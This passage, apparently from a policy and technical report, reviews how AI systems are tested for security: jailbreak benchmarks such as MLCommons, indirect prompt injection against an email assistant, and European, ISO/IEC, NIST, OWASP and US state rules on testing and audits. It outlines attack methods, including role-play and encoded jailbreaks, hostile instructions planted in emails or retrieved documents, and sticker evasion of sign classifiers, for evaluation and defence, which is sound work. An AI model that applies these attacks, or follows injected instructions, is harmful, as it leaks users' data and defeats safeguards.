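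The competition's rates cannot be compared with those from January 2025 because its attackers also had to keep the user from noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the competition, says a version covering newer models will follow. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST started a testbed in July 2026 that evaluates models on data it keeps secret.

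### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, is an attempt to hold nearly all the conditions equal. It covers eight models with openly available weights, three small and five large. Each test consists of one text message and one text answer, so the benchmark does not cover images, long conversations or agents with tools. Version 0.5 did accept images with text, according to MLCommons.

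Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They sent each request to every model as it was, then again after altering it with known jailbreak techniques. The drop in the share of safe answers is the "resilience gap":

> resilience gap = safe answers without attack (%) − safe answers under attack (%)

An ensemble of language models gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, an answer that gets a 2 on either counts as unsafe.

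The benchmark then divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A model gets "Very Good" for a ratio of up to 0.5 and "Poor" for a ratio of 3 or more. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1%, regardless of the reference model's rate.

Overall, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the small models, which implies that it averaged roughly zero for the large ones. Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models had recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given disguised answers that the judge did not understand.

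The results also differed by category. The unsafe rate for violent crime rose the most, from 1.56% to 16.67%, but the first figure is very uncertain because it works out at only three answers out of 192. The rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks that encoded or slightly altered the request did so 12% to 15% of the time.

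The judge is the main weakness. On a set of responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers even if all of them were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the published results. Most of the labels also came from one person.

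Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to one another. This is plausible if the judge's mistakes affect all models equally, though they accept that this may not always be the case. They have withheld each model's results by category because they cannot yet give proper margins of error.

The team also excluded models that had helped to create the attacks, because those attacks might work unusually well on them. One such model, a small one from Alibaba's Qwen family, was tested by mistake, so its gap may be overstated. Maple and colleagues calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

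Even results from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. The gap for text was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in the later version, but the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the fall is not evidence that models became safer.

### One figure for buyers

A single score can mislead buyers even when it is calculated correctly. The benchmark's average gap of 7.57 points describes neither the small models nor the large ones. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-message benchmarks, including MLCommons' AILuminate family, understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. It wants developers to publish success rates for each type of attack with every release.

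Buyers still have to choose, and few can study the results of every attack on every product. MLCommons argues that a shared benchmark lets developers demonstrate reliability, regulators base rules on common measures, and the public see how systems resist misuse. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* suggests that a company can also use its benchmark score to set a target, fix a product and test it again. Developers have asked for something similar for agents. CAISI requested information on agent security in January 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, responded. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) called for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection.

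Test results can be compared by the cost of an attack instead of its success rate. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage because it reflects the effort an attack takes. But it depends on the testers' skill, and a buyer could not use a figure for help with biological weapons to judge whether an email assistant leaks messages.

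The case for a common figure is convincing if buyers use it only to narrow the choice among similar products tested in the same way. For the final decision, they need the results for the harms they care about.

### The minimum record

A result is reusable if someone else can repeat the test, or at least tell whether another result is comparable to it. A minimum record for the email assistant might look like this, with invented figures.

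| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Product and model versions, temperature, standing instructions, tools, permissions, dates of the test |
| Safeguards | Mail filter on, no confirmation before sending |
| Attacker and attacks | Can send mail to the user but not read the inbox; 60 messages from a public set and 40 written against this product |
| Attempts | Ten per message, each in a fresh mailbox, with no changes between attempts |
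| Success rule | A secret planted in the mailbox reaches an outside address |
| Judge | A program that searches outgoing mail for the secret; a person checked 50 logs and found no mistakes |
| Result | 4 of 100 messages worked at least once (95% interval about 1.6% to 9.8%); 11 of 1,000 attempts worked |
| Breakdown | All four messages were among the 40 written against this product |
| Control | The assistant completed 97 of 100 ordinary tasks |

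The vendor could truthfully advertise a success rate of 4%, 1.1% or, for the public messages alone, zero. Readers who have the counts can work out whichever rate they need.

Testers should also keep every input and output. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* is a better example. It provides the models' final answers under five jailbreak methods and stores each judge's decisions separately, so a researcher with a better judge can rescore the old answers. Where publishing the attacks would be dangerous, testers can keep the full record for authorised auditors, as Maple and colleagues did.

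## Standards and laws that require testing without fixing the method

A vendor can choose whether to keep such a record for its email assistant. Official standards and new laws have begun to require security tests or audits of AI, but they let the company decide how to fill in almost every row of that table.

### The European baseline standard

In December 2025, ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and each is split into numbered provisions. Most provisions apply to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, or to system operators, who deploy and maintain it, though one company can be both.

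The standard is voluntary, but a company that claims to conform must follow the provisions that use "shall". Provisions that use "should" are recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards, but adoption does not make it mandatory for companies.

These provisions matter most for testing and disclosure:

| Provision | What it asks | Force | What it leaves open |
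|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers test all models, applications and systems they release, as part of a security assessment | Shall | The attacks, the effort, the success rule and the acceptable result |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operators test before deployment, with developers' support | Shall | The same, and how much support is enough |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should | Whether any outsider tests the product |
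| 5.2.5-3 | Developers share their findings with operators | Should | Whether operators see the results |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall | Which evaluations |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test again | Should | Which updates are major |
| 5.2.2-4 | Both publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy | Shall | Which findings it covers and what happens to a report |

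Provision 5.2.5-1 is a single sentence that specifies no set of attacks, metric or pass mark. It does not require the product to do well in testing, so a developer that tests an email assistant, finds a serious leak and releases the product anyway has still complied.

Other provisions partly close that gap. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify how strong an attack. No system could withstand every attack, and ETSI accepts elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators choose their controls by weighing considerations that include cost and their own company's tolerance for risk, so each company in effect decides how much protection is enough.

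The standard also gives little guidance on which attacks to test. Its introduction names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but none of the provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling recommends, but does not require, covering attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers). An assessor could still object if the maker of an email assistant ignored hostile emails, but only by relying on the general requirement to analyse threats.

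Some of the duties do not work well together. An operator must re-run evaluations on a model it intends to use, but the developer is only encouraged to share its own findings, so the operator may not know what the developer tried. Retesting after a major update is only recommended, but 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test everything they release, which includes updated products. If a vendor replaces the language model in its email assistant without a new test, assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it has broken a rule.

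A short web page with an address for reports would probably satisfy provision 5.2.2-4 on disclosure, even if the policy excluded jailbreaks, set no deadline for a reply and promised researchers no protection from legal action. A less obvious provision, 5.1.3-2, may do more. It requires developers who identify a security threat they cannot resolve, such as prompt injection, to tell the system operators, who must then tell the users. But the warning goes only to operators and users in the developer's own supply chain, so a rival developer whose model has the same weakness may never hear of it.

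**It is not entirely clear which AI systems the standard covers.** Its scope "includes" systems that incorporate deep neural networks, such as generative AI. This covers the email assistant and almost certainly the road-sign classifier, but many malware detectors and credit models use decision trees or simpler statistics. The standard's definition of a developer refers to all AI technologies, which suggests a wider scope, though the maker of such a malware detector could argue that the standard does not apply.

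### Where the text came from, and how to assess it

EN 304 223 began as a British code of practice. Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, traces ETSI's earlier specification, TS 104 223, to a public consultation on that code. ETSI published the specification in April 2025, put a revised text through its approval procedure for European Standards from September to December, and adopted it as EN 304 223. One definition in the standard still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers. According to Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, the UK planned to update its code to match the new standard. The standard's wording is general partly because the original code had to suit organisations of every size and kind.

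ETSI describes a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. It could specify, for example, what evidence an assessor should ask for before accepting that a company has tested its product.

TS 104 216 cannot by itself supply the missing test method. An assessor who checks a product against provision 5.2.5-1 of EN 304 223 is checking only that a test took place, and any pass mark would have to come from another source. A company can also conform to EN 304 223 without using TS 104 216, because the standard lists it as an informative reference and has no normative references, which would be compulsory. TS 104 216 will therefore raise the quality of tests only where a customer, a certifier or a regulator requires its use.

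### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fifth paragraph, they must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

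- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more specific than the ETSI standard about what can go wrong, but it does not define the "appropriate" level of protection it requires. It applies only to high-risk systems. A bank's credit model is high-risk because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. An ordinary email assistant is not on the list, and the Act leaves cars mostly to the separate rules on vehicle approval.

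The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The supporting standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft, prEN 18282. Europe's other two official standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing it at the European Commission's request, and the May 2026 version is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. It could therefore matter far more for high-risk systems than EN 304 223.

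The draft went out for comment in the same month. The catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the German consultation. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure under which a draft with enough support at this stage can skip the final vote, and comments on it are left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

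The draft has a chapter on verification and testing, with separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red teaming. It also has headings for the attacker's knowledge and for acceptance criteria, both of which EN 304 223 leaves out. This is an advance because it should make a provider state its assumptions about the attacker and the result it would accept. But the chapter is only about four pages long, so it probably lists the decisions providers should make and leaves them to choose the attacks and numbers. Like EN 304 223, the draft has no normative references, so it makes no outside test method compulsory.

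Two further details could lead companies to run different tests. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". A laboratory could take this to mean slight changes to every pixel and never try a sticker, although the draft's separate definition of model evasion is broad enough to include one. The draft also lets a provider use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. That flexibility is sensible for new kinds of system, but somebody has to judge whether the justification is good enough.

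The draft covers threats to generative AI in less detail than older attacks. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems in Article 15, but has only one section, of about a page, on threats to generative models. It defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and ISO/IEC 27090

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers most software and connected devices, whether or not they use AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

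This duty covers only weaknesses that a malicious party has already used. Suppose the email assistant is a product under the Act. If criminals use a hostile message to steal its users' mail, the manufacturer must report the vulnerability, but the 24-hour rule does not apply if a researcher finds the weakness first and tells the manufacturer. The Act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include regular security tests and a policy on coordinated disclosure. The Act requires the tests to be effective but does not specify a method for AI, and cars again have their own rules.

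If a high-risk AI system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, its manufacturer can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and showing in the declaration of conformity that the product has the protection Article 15 requires. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but neither law specifies how to measure the protection.

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance standard, on 14 October 2026 to help organisations of any size understand, detect and mitigate security threats to AI systems. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the commentary site ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, and gives about a page of advice on each.

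A page of advice can help a company decide what to test for, but is too short to define a test. ISO27001security adds that the standard focuses on deliberate attacks that concern the owner of an AI system, and largely leaves out accidents and harm to third parties from misuse. Its scope is therefore close to the narrow, property-based idea of a vulnerability. The standard may be most useful as a source of shared terms. For instance, the European draft takes its definition of a data poisoning attack from an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes.

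### Audits required by US states

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls Illinois SB 315 the first US law to require large AI developers to have third-party audits. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the audit requirement covers only those that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

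From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also hire an independent auditor each year to check that it has complied with this part of the law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

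The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. For the safety of a language model, it may settle how an auditor handles evidence and conflicts of interest, but it does not specify how many jailbreaks to try. The law also does not require the auditor to attack the model, since the audit is of the developer's compliance. The developer writes the framework, so a developer that promises only light testing may find it easier to comply than one that promises a lot. Cattell and colleagues found that makers of model cards have a similar reason to promise little.

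The law requires each audit report to describe the audit's methodology and the information the auditor reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Readers could then see that one auditor examined test logs while another only interviewed managers. But redactions may hide some of the detail, and the developer can restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying.

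The Illinois law does little to get ordinary weaknesses reported. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but most kinds of incident the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A researcher's new jailbreak or a leak of somebody's email would not normally qualify.

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. They must be independent of the company they examine, and their reports must include a signed statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct. These rules govern the auditor's conduct, and an auditor could meet them however thorough the examination was.

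According to Senator McNerney's office, the companion law SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations that assess AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two years before the register has to open.

Speakers at the hearings on AB 1405 disagreed about whether registration should come before agreed methods. Citizen Portal reports that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to financial audits, which give outsiders confidence in a business. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft "premature". She argued that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality.

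Bennett's objection is stronger on method. Financial auditors can check a company's profit because accounting rules define profit, whereas AI auditors have no comparable rule for an acceptable rate of successful attacks. Until such a rule exists, registration can still discourage conflicts of interest and give the state somewhere to send complaints. The final version of the law also moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, leaving more time to agree on methods.

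### Two companies that both comply

Suppose two companies want to comply with provision 5.2.5-1. Each sells an email assistant that leaks a message in 2% of attempts with a hostile email, and the attempts are independent.

The first company takes 20 published attack messages and sends each one once. At a 2% leak rate per attempt, it has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no leaks. The second company also writes its own attacks and makes 1,000 attempts, so it should expect about 20 leaks and is almost certain to see at least one. Both companies comply if their tests are part of a security assessment. But the first can probably report truthfully that its test found nothing, while the second has a list of failures to explain, so a customer who sees only the two summaries may buy from the company that tested less.

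The choice of test is even wider for the road-sign classifier. One car maker could spend an afternoon running AutoAttack against the bare model, while another could run the full road test outlined earlier, with printed stickers and repeated drives. Both would have tested a released system, but the road tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the first result would poorly predict the second.

General rules still have an important advantage, which is that they stay valid when attacks change. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022 and took about four years, during which prompt injection went from a new term to a central concern for products like the email assistant. A compulsory list of attacks from 2022 would probably have left it out. Provision 5.2.5-1 covers it without any change in wording, along with any technique invented next year.

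A general rule also makes it easy to prove a violation when a company has released a product without any test, because the company can't defend itself by disputing metrics. Even a basic test may be a real improvement for a small firm that has never thought about hostile emails.

The wording of EN 304 223 cannot separate a weak test from a strong one. An experienced assessor could refuse to accept 20 messages as a serious test, but another might accept them, and the standard gives neither a basis for the decision. The advantage of lasting rules is a convincing reason to leave particular attacks out of them, but a much less convincing reason to leave out test quality altogether.

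A rule could demand more without naming a technique by requiring the company to publish the five parts of its test, from the system to the budget, and the number of failures. This requirement would work for attacks that use stickers or emails and for attacks nobody has thought of yet. It would also show a buyer that one assistant had faced 20 attempts and the other 1,000. Once method standards such as the ISO/IEC 42119 series are ready, a later edition of the rule could make one of them compulsory through a normative reference.

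## Standards that describe how to test

A law can require a test method only if someone has written it. The broadest attempt to write test methods for AI is the international ISO/IEC 42119 series. NIST, the OWASP AI Exchange and several governments have also produced guidance. Most of these documents describe how to plan a test and leave the tester to choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark.

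### How ISO/IEC 42119 divides the work

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI. Its introduction lists three companion documents. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). Part 7 is to cover red teaming for every kind of AI system. Part 8 is to cover only generative systems that take a text prompt and return text.

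Of these four, only Part 2 has been published, in November 2025. Part 3, which was still a draft in 2026, includes formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system has some property) and simulation, according to ISO/IEC. A car maker could use simulation to test sign recognition in weather that is hard to arrange on a real road.

Parts 7 and 8 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* are less advanced. ISO gives a project the code 20.00 when it joins a committee's work programme and 60.60 when the finished document is published. Part 7 reached 20.00 on 15 April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Part 8 was also at 20.00 in June 2026, although a working group had prepared a draft. A regulator that wants to cite a finished ISO/IEC method for red teaming AI will therefore probably have to wait some time.

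### What Part 2 asks of a tester

Part 2 is 34 pages long and relies on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series for testing any kind of software. Testers "shall" follow that series' processes and produce its documents, and both of the relevant parts are normative references. Part 2 therefore makes an outside method compulsory, which neither EN 304 223 nor the European draft for Article 15 does. But the method it makes compulsory is a general one, and the choice of tests depends on risk:

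1. List what could go wrong, by going through the system's functions and components or using a checklist of quality characteristics.
2. Estimate how serious each problem would be and how likely it is.
3. Combine the two estimates into a level of exposure, and rank the risks.
4. Decide how to treat each risk. Testing is one option, but a company may also accept the risk, transfer it to somebody else or prepare a contingency plan.
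5. For each risk that needs a test, choose the stage of testing, the quality to test for and a technique for designing the test cases.

Suppose the email assistant's maker scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A hostile message that makes the assistant forward private mail might score 5 × 4 = 20, while a clumsy summary might score 2 × 5 = 10. The maker would then prioritise the leak.

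Software testers usually start with small units of code and finish with the complete system. ISO/IEC adds two stages for AI, one for a model's data and one for the model itself, and a product with several models needs both stages for each model. The forwarded mail case would also need a test of the complete system, because the assistant's permissions and confirmation steps are outside the model. Part 2 also describes periodically repeating the original model tests as essential once a product is in use, which would help to detect when a provider changes the model without notice.

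One technique in Part 2 is equivalence partitioning. The tester divides possible inputs into groups, each containing inputs the software should treat alike, tries at least one input from each group, and reports the share of groups covered. For the assistant, the groups might be hostile text in the body of a message, in an attachment and in a calendar invitation. Three messages, one for each group, would then give 100% coverage.

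In an ordinary program, testing one input in a group is a reasonable guide to the others because the same code usually handles them all. This is much less reliable for a language model, where one hostile message may fail and another that differs by a few words may succeed. Part 2 also has a section on specialist coverage measures for AI. Even a detailed coverage measure only shows which parts of a system or its inputs the tester reached, so a test can achieve full coverage with weak attacks.

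Part 2 is mainly a guide to finding faults. It defines 46 terms, including "concept drift" (a change in the input data over time that makes a model perform worse), but not "attack", "threat" or "red teaming". The definitions mention security testing only as an example of a type of test. Part 2 is therefore more useful to a bank whose credit model may be out of date than to a team trying to break into a mailbox.

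Estimating likelihood is a particular problem. Part 2 mentions the quality of the requirements, the abilities of the staff, the complexity of the system and historical information as possible evidence. These can help predict accidents, but an attacker deliberately looks for the weak point. If the assistant's maker has no record of past attacks, it might give the forwarded mail a likelihood of 1, which lowers the exposure to 5 and ranks the leak below the clumsy summary.

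The OWASP AI Exchange has a better rule for security, which is that testers should assume attackers know every attack in the test set. The likelihood of an attack is therefore high wherever an attacker can type directly into the system. For indirect prompt injection, the likelihood depends on whether the attacker can find a route into the data and use it unnoticed. Anybody can send an email, so the maker of a system that reads email should rate the likelihood as high even if nobody has tried yet.

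### Parts 7 and 8: every system or one kind

According to its published scope, ISO/IEC's Part 7 provides "technology-agnostic" guidance on terms, risks, attack vectors, planning, execution and reporting for all types of AI systems. That would include the road-sign classifier, the malware detector and the email assistant. A reader familiar with one Part 7 report could find the threat model and the findings in another, even if it covered a very different product.

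However, guidance that covers all three cannot treat any of them in depth, because stickers and hostile emails need different limits. Part 7 may well include examples, but the tester will still have to supply most of the technical content.

ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 8 describes Part 2 and the work on verification as high-level documents that cover any type of AI but lack specific guidance on assessing text-to-text generative systems. It also calls current methods fragmented. Part 8 is intended to address these problems by explaining how to use red teaming and benchmarking together and how to interpret and document the results.

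The narrower scope allows detailed discussion of prompts, conversations and answers. Red teaming under Part 8 means attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning, model inversion and the wider penetration testing that security teams do. The sign classifier and the malware detector are outside the scope entirely.

The email assistant is on the border of what Part 8 covers. Its summaries are text produced from text, but the serious harm happens when it sends a message. One laboratory could test the model's request to send mail, arguing that the request is itself text, while another could test only the words on the screen. A hospital assistant that reads scanned letters would raise a similar question, because a scan is an image. Products have been moving away from the kind of system Part 8 covers, so a narrow standard may become less useful over time.

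Even this detailed part will leave out important details, such as a minimum number of prompts. The proposal is for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification". The Singapore agencies behind it say it will make results more reproducible and comparable (Ler, 2026, *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*). But if two laboratories follow Part 8, and one tries each prompt once while the other tries it 50 times, their success rates will not be comparable. Part 8 could deal with this by requiring laboratories to report how many times they tried each prompt, even if it doesn't set a number.

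IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the committee considered the proposal in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies in Singapore. The proposal builds on Singapore's Starter Kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications based on language models. This should help, since the kit's users will already have found some of the unclear instructions.

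A pair of documents like this is still a sensible design. Part 7 can standardise the procedure and the report, and Part 8 can add what is specific to text. The proposal lists Part 7 among the "existing standards" it builds on, although Part 7 is unfinished, so a delay to Part 7 could hold up Part 8. The larger gap is that none of the companion parts listed in Part 2 is specific to images, tables or agents, so testers of those systems would have only the general standard.

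### NIST's guidance on evaluation

NIST proposed a general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which it would hand over to the international standards bodies as a "zero draft". NIST expected the draft to help people design suitable tests but not to prescribe methods, because the methods were changing too quickly.

In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, arguing that some practices for such systems are less relevant to narrow AI. The technical point is sound, but the appendix would have drawn on practices recently documented by the Forum itself, an industry group that represents the developers of those systems. It would not have helped organisations with narrow AI, such as a bank with a credit model.

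AI 800-2 is more specific and covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the agent-hijacking tests, is responsible for the draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST requested comments on the first public draft by 31 March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The guidance can improve how testers run a fixed set of questions, but such a set cannot adapt to a product's defences as a human attacker can.

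NIST has also worked on the statistics. In AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases these models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A simple version for attacks on one product would be:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

Here p is the chance that a particular hostile message succeeds, a measures how easy the product is to attack on average, and u measures how much stronger or weaker than average the message is. If a is −3.9, an average message succeeds about 2% of the time. A strong message with u = 2 succeeds about 13% of the time, and a weak one with u = −2 succeeds about 0.3% of the time. The tester estimates from the data how much u varies.

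This method would help when a tester sends each of 100 messages ten times, because the calculation would not treat the 1,000 attempts as independent. NIST's three benchmarks were general ones such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the method's value for security tests is still unknown. An attacker also has no reason to pick messages at random and would keep using the strongest one, which is hard to judge from an estimate for the average message.

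In August 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, AI 200-2. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment out of several "events", each producing data on something the organisation wants to measure. NIST calls the result a TEVV-Athlon. For the hospital assistant, one event might involve planting a hostile referral letter, and another might involve asking ordinary questions about doses.

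The framework is meant for statistical models, language models, multimodal models (which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images) and agents. It can apply to all of these because each organisation builds its own assessment. Two hospitals could therefore both follow it but run different events, much as they could with modules for a shared harness.

NIST's control overlays for AI adapt a general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, to help an organisation decide which safeguards it needs. The organisation still needs a method from elsewhere to test whether those safeguards resist an attack.

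### Procedures that a tester can follow

The testing chapter of the OWASP AI Exchange gives more instruction than the ISO/IEC scopes do. It has step-by-step procedures for testing for evasion and prompt injection, and separate guidance for agents and for systems that search documents.

Testers begin the evasion procedure by deciding which changes a real attacker could make, given the equipment, the surroundings and any checks on the input. If a model receives pictures straight from a low-resolution camera, for example, an attacker has little control over individual pixels. For the road-sign classifier, stickers would therefore be more feasible than slight changes spread across the picture. Local changes such as stickers may have a higher limit or none.

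The tester then searches for harmful inputs in up to four ways:

- with full knowledge of the model, if the attacker could plausibly obtain its parameters
- using only the model's answers
- on a substitute model, transferring whatever works to the real one
- by educated guesses, such as checking whether the model takes a red balloon on a pavement for a stop sign

The system fails as soon as one search finds a feasible input with unacceptable consequences, so later searches are unnecessary. This is efficient for deciding whether to release a product but poor for comparing two products that both fail, because it gives neither a rate nor a count of the remaining weaknesses.

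The prompt injection procedure uses the tailored attacks described earlier. Testers run them several times, varying the wording or encoding to try to get past filters. The verdict depends on how severe the harm would be and how likely the attack is. A successful attack may be acceptable if it raises an alarm and somebody can respond in time. For the email assistant, that exception should be narrow, because nobody can recall a message once it has reached a stranger.

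Scores are hard to compare because testers are told to first remove attacks whose consequences the organisation would accept. Suppose 20 of 200 attack messages would succeed, a rate of 10%. The maker removes 40 that could only produce rude replies, 12 of which would have succeeded. Now 8 of 160 succeed, and the rate is 5%. The removal is reasonable for the maker's own decision, but a customer who minds rude replies needs to know which messages the maker removed.

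The guidance is particularly concrete on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a product searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. To test the hospital assistant, a tester would put a hostile instruction in a document, load the document by the normal route, and check that a search can find it before testing whether the model obeys the instruction. Otherwise, the attack might fail only because the document never reached the model.

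The tester would also query the search index with different users' credentials. If the index returns a patient's record to someone who is not allowed to see it, the system fails, even if the language model then does not use the record. A test that looked only at the final answer would miss this failure. The tester would then check whether deleted or restricted documents are also gone from the index and any stored search results.

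For agents, the chapter divides penetration testing into four layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents. Testers should decide in advance how deeply to cover each layer and should report any category they did not test. They should also report how often each failure recurs, not just a single pass or fail. The chapter lists OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide for further reading.

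### The documents side by side

Entries for unfinished documents follow their published scopes or descriptions.

| Document | System types | Attack families, and whether it names them | Metric and pass mark | Independent tester | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | All AI, including expert systems | Whatever the risk assessment selects; no attacks among its definitions | Coverage measures; acceptable performance in the intended use | Not part of its scope | Published November 2025 |
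| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | All AI | Red teaming in general; the scope names no attacks | None in the scope | Not part of its scope | Approved work item, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Text-to-text generative systems | Attacks through prompts; excludes poisoning and model inversion | Qualitative; no minimum number of prompts | Not part of its scope | Approved work item, June 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Language models | Automated benchmarks, which need not involve attacks | Benchmark scores | No requirement; voluntary practices | First draft; comments due by 31 March 2026 |
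| NIST AI 200-2 | Statistical, language and multimodal models, and agents | Whatever the organisation includes | Measures chosen by the organisation | No requirement; organisations build their own assessments | First draft, August 2026 |
| OWASP AI Exchange, testing chapter | Predictive and generative AI, including agents | Names many; full procedures for evasion and prompt injection | Fails if the harm is unacceptable; rates for agents | Asks for expertise in AI and in attacks, not independence | Available online and updated |

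Testers have the best guidance and tools for text attacks on language models. Several of the documents cover language models specifically, and the OWASP AI Exchange supplies both a procedure and sources of ready-made attacks. Testers are also fairly well equipped for evasion of image classifiers, because they can use the OWASP procedure and AutoAttack, which builds on a long research tradition.

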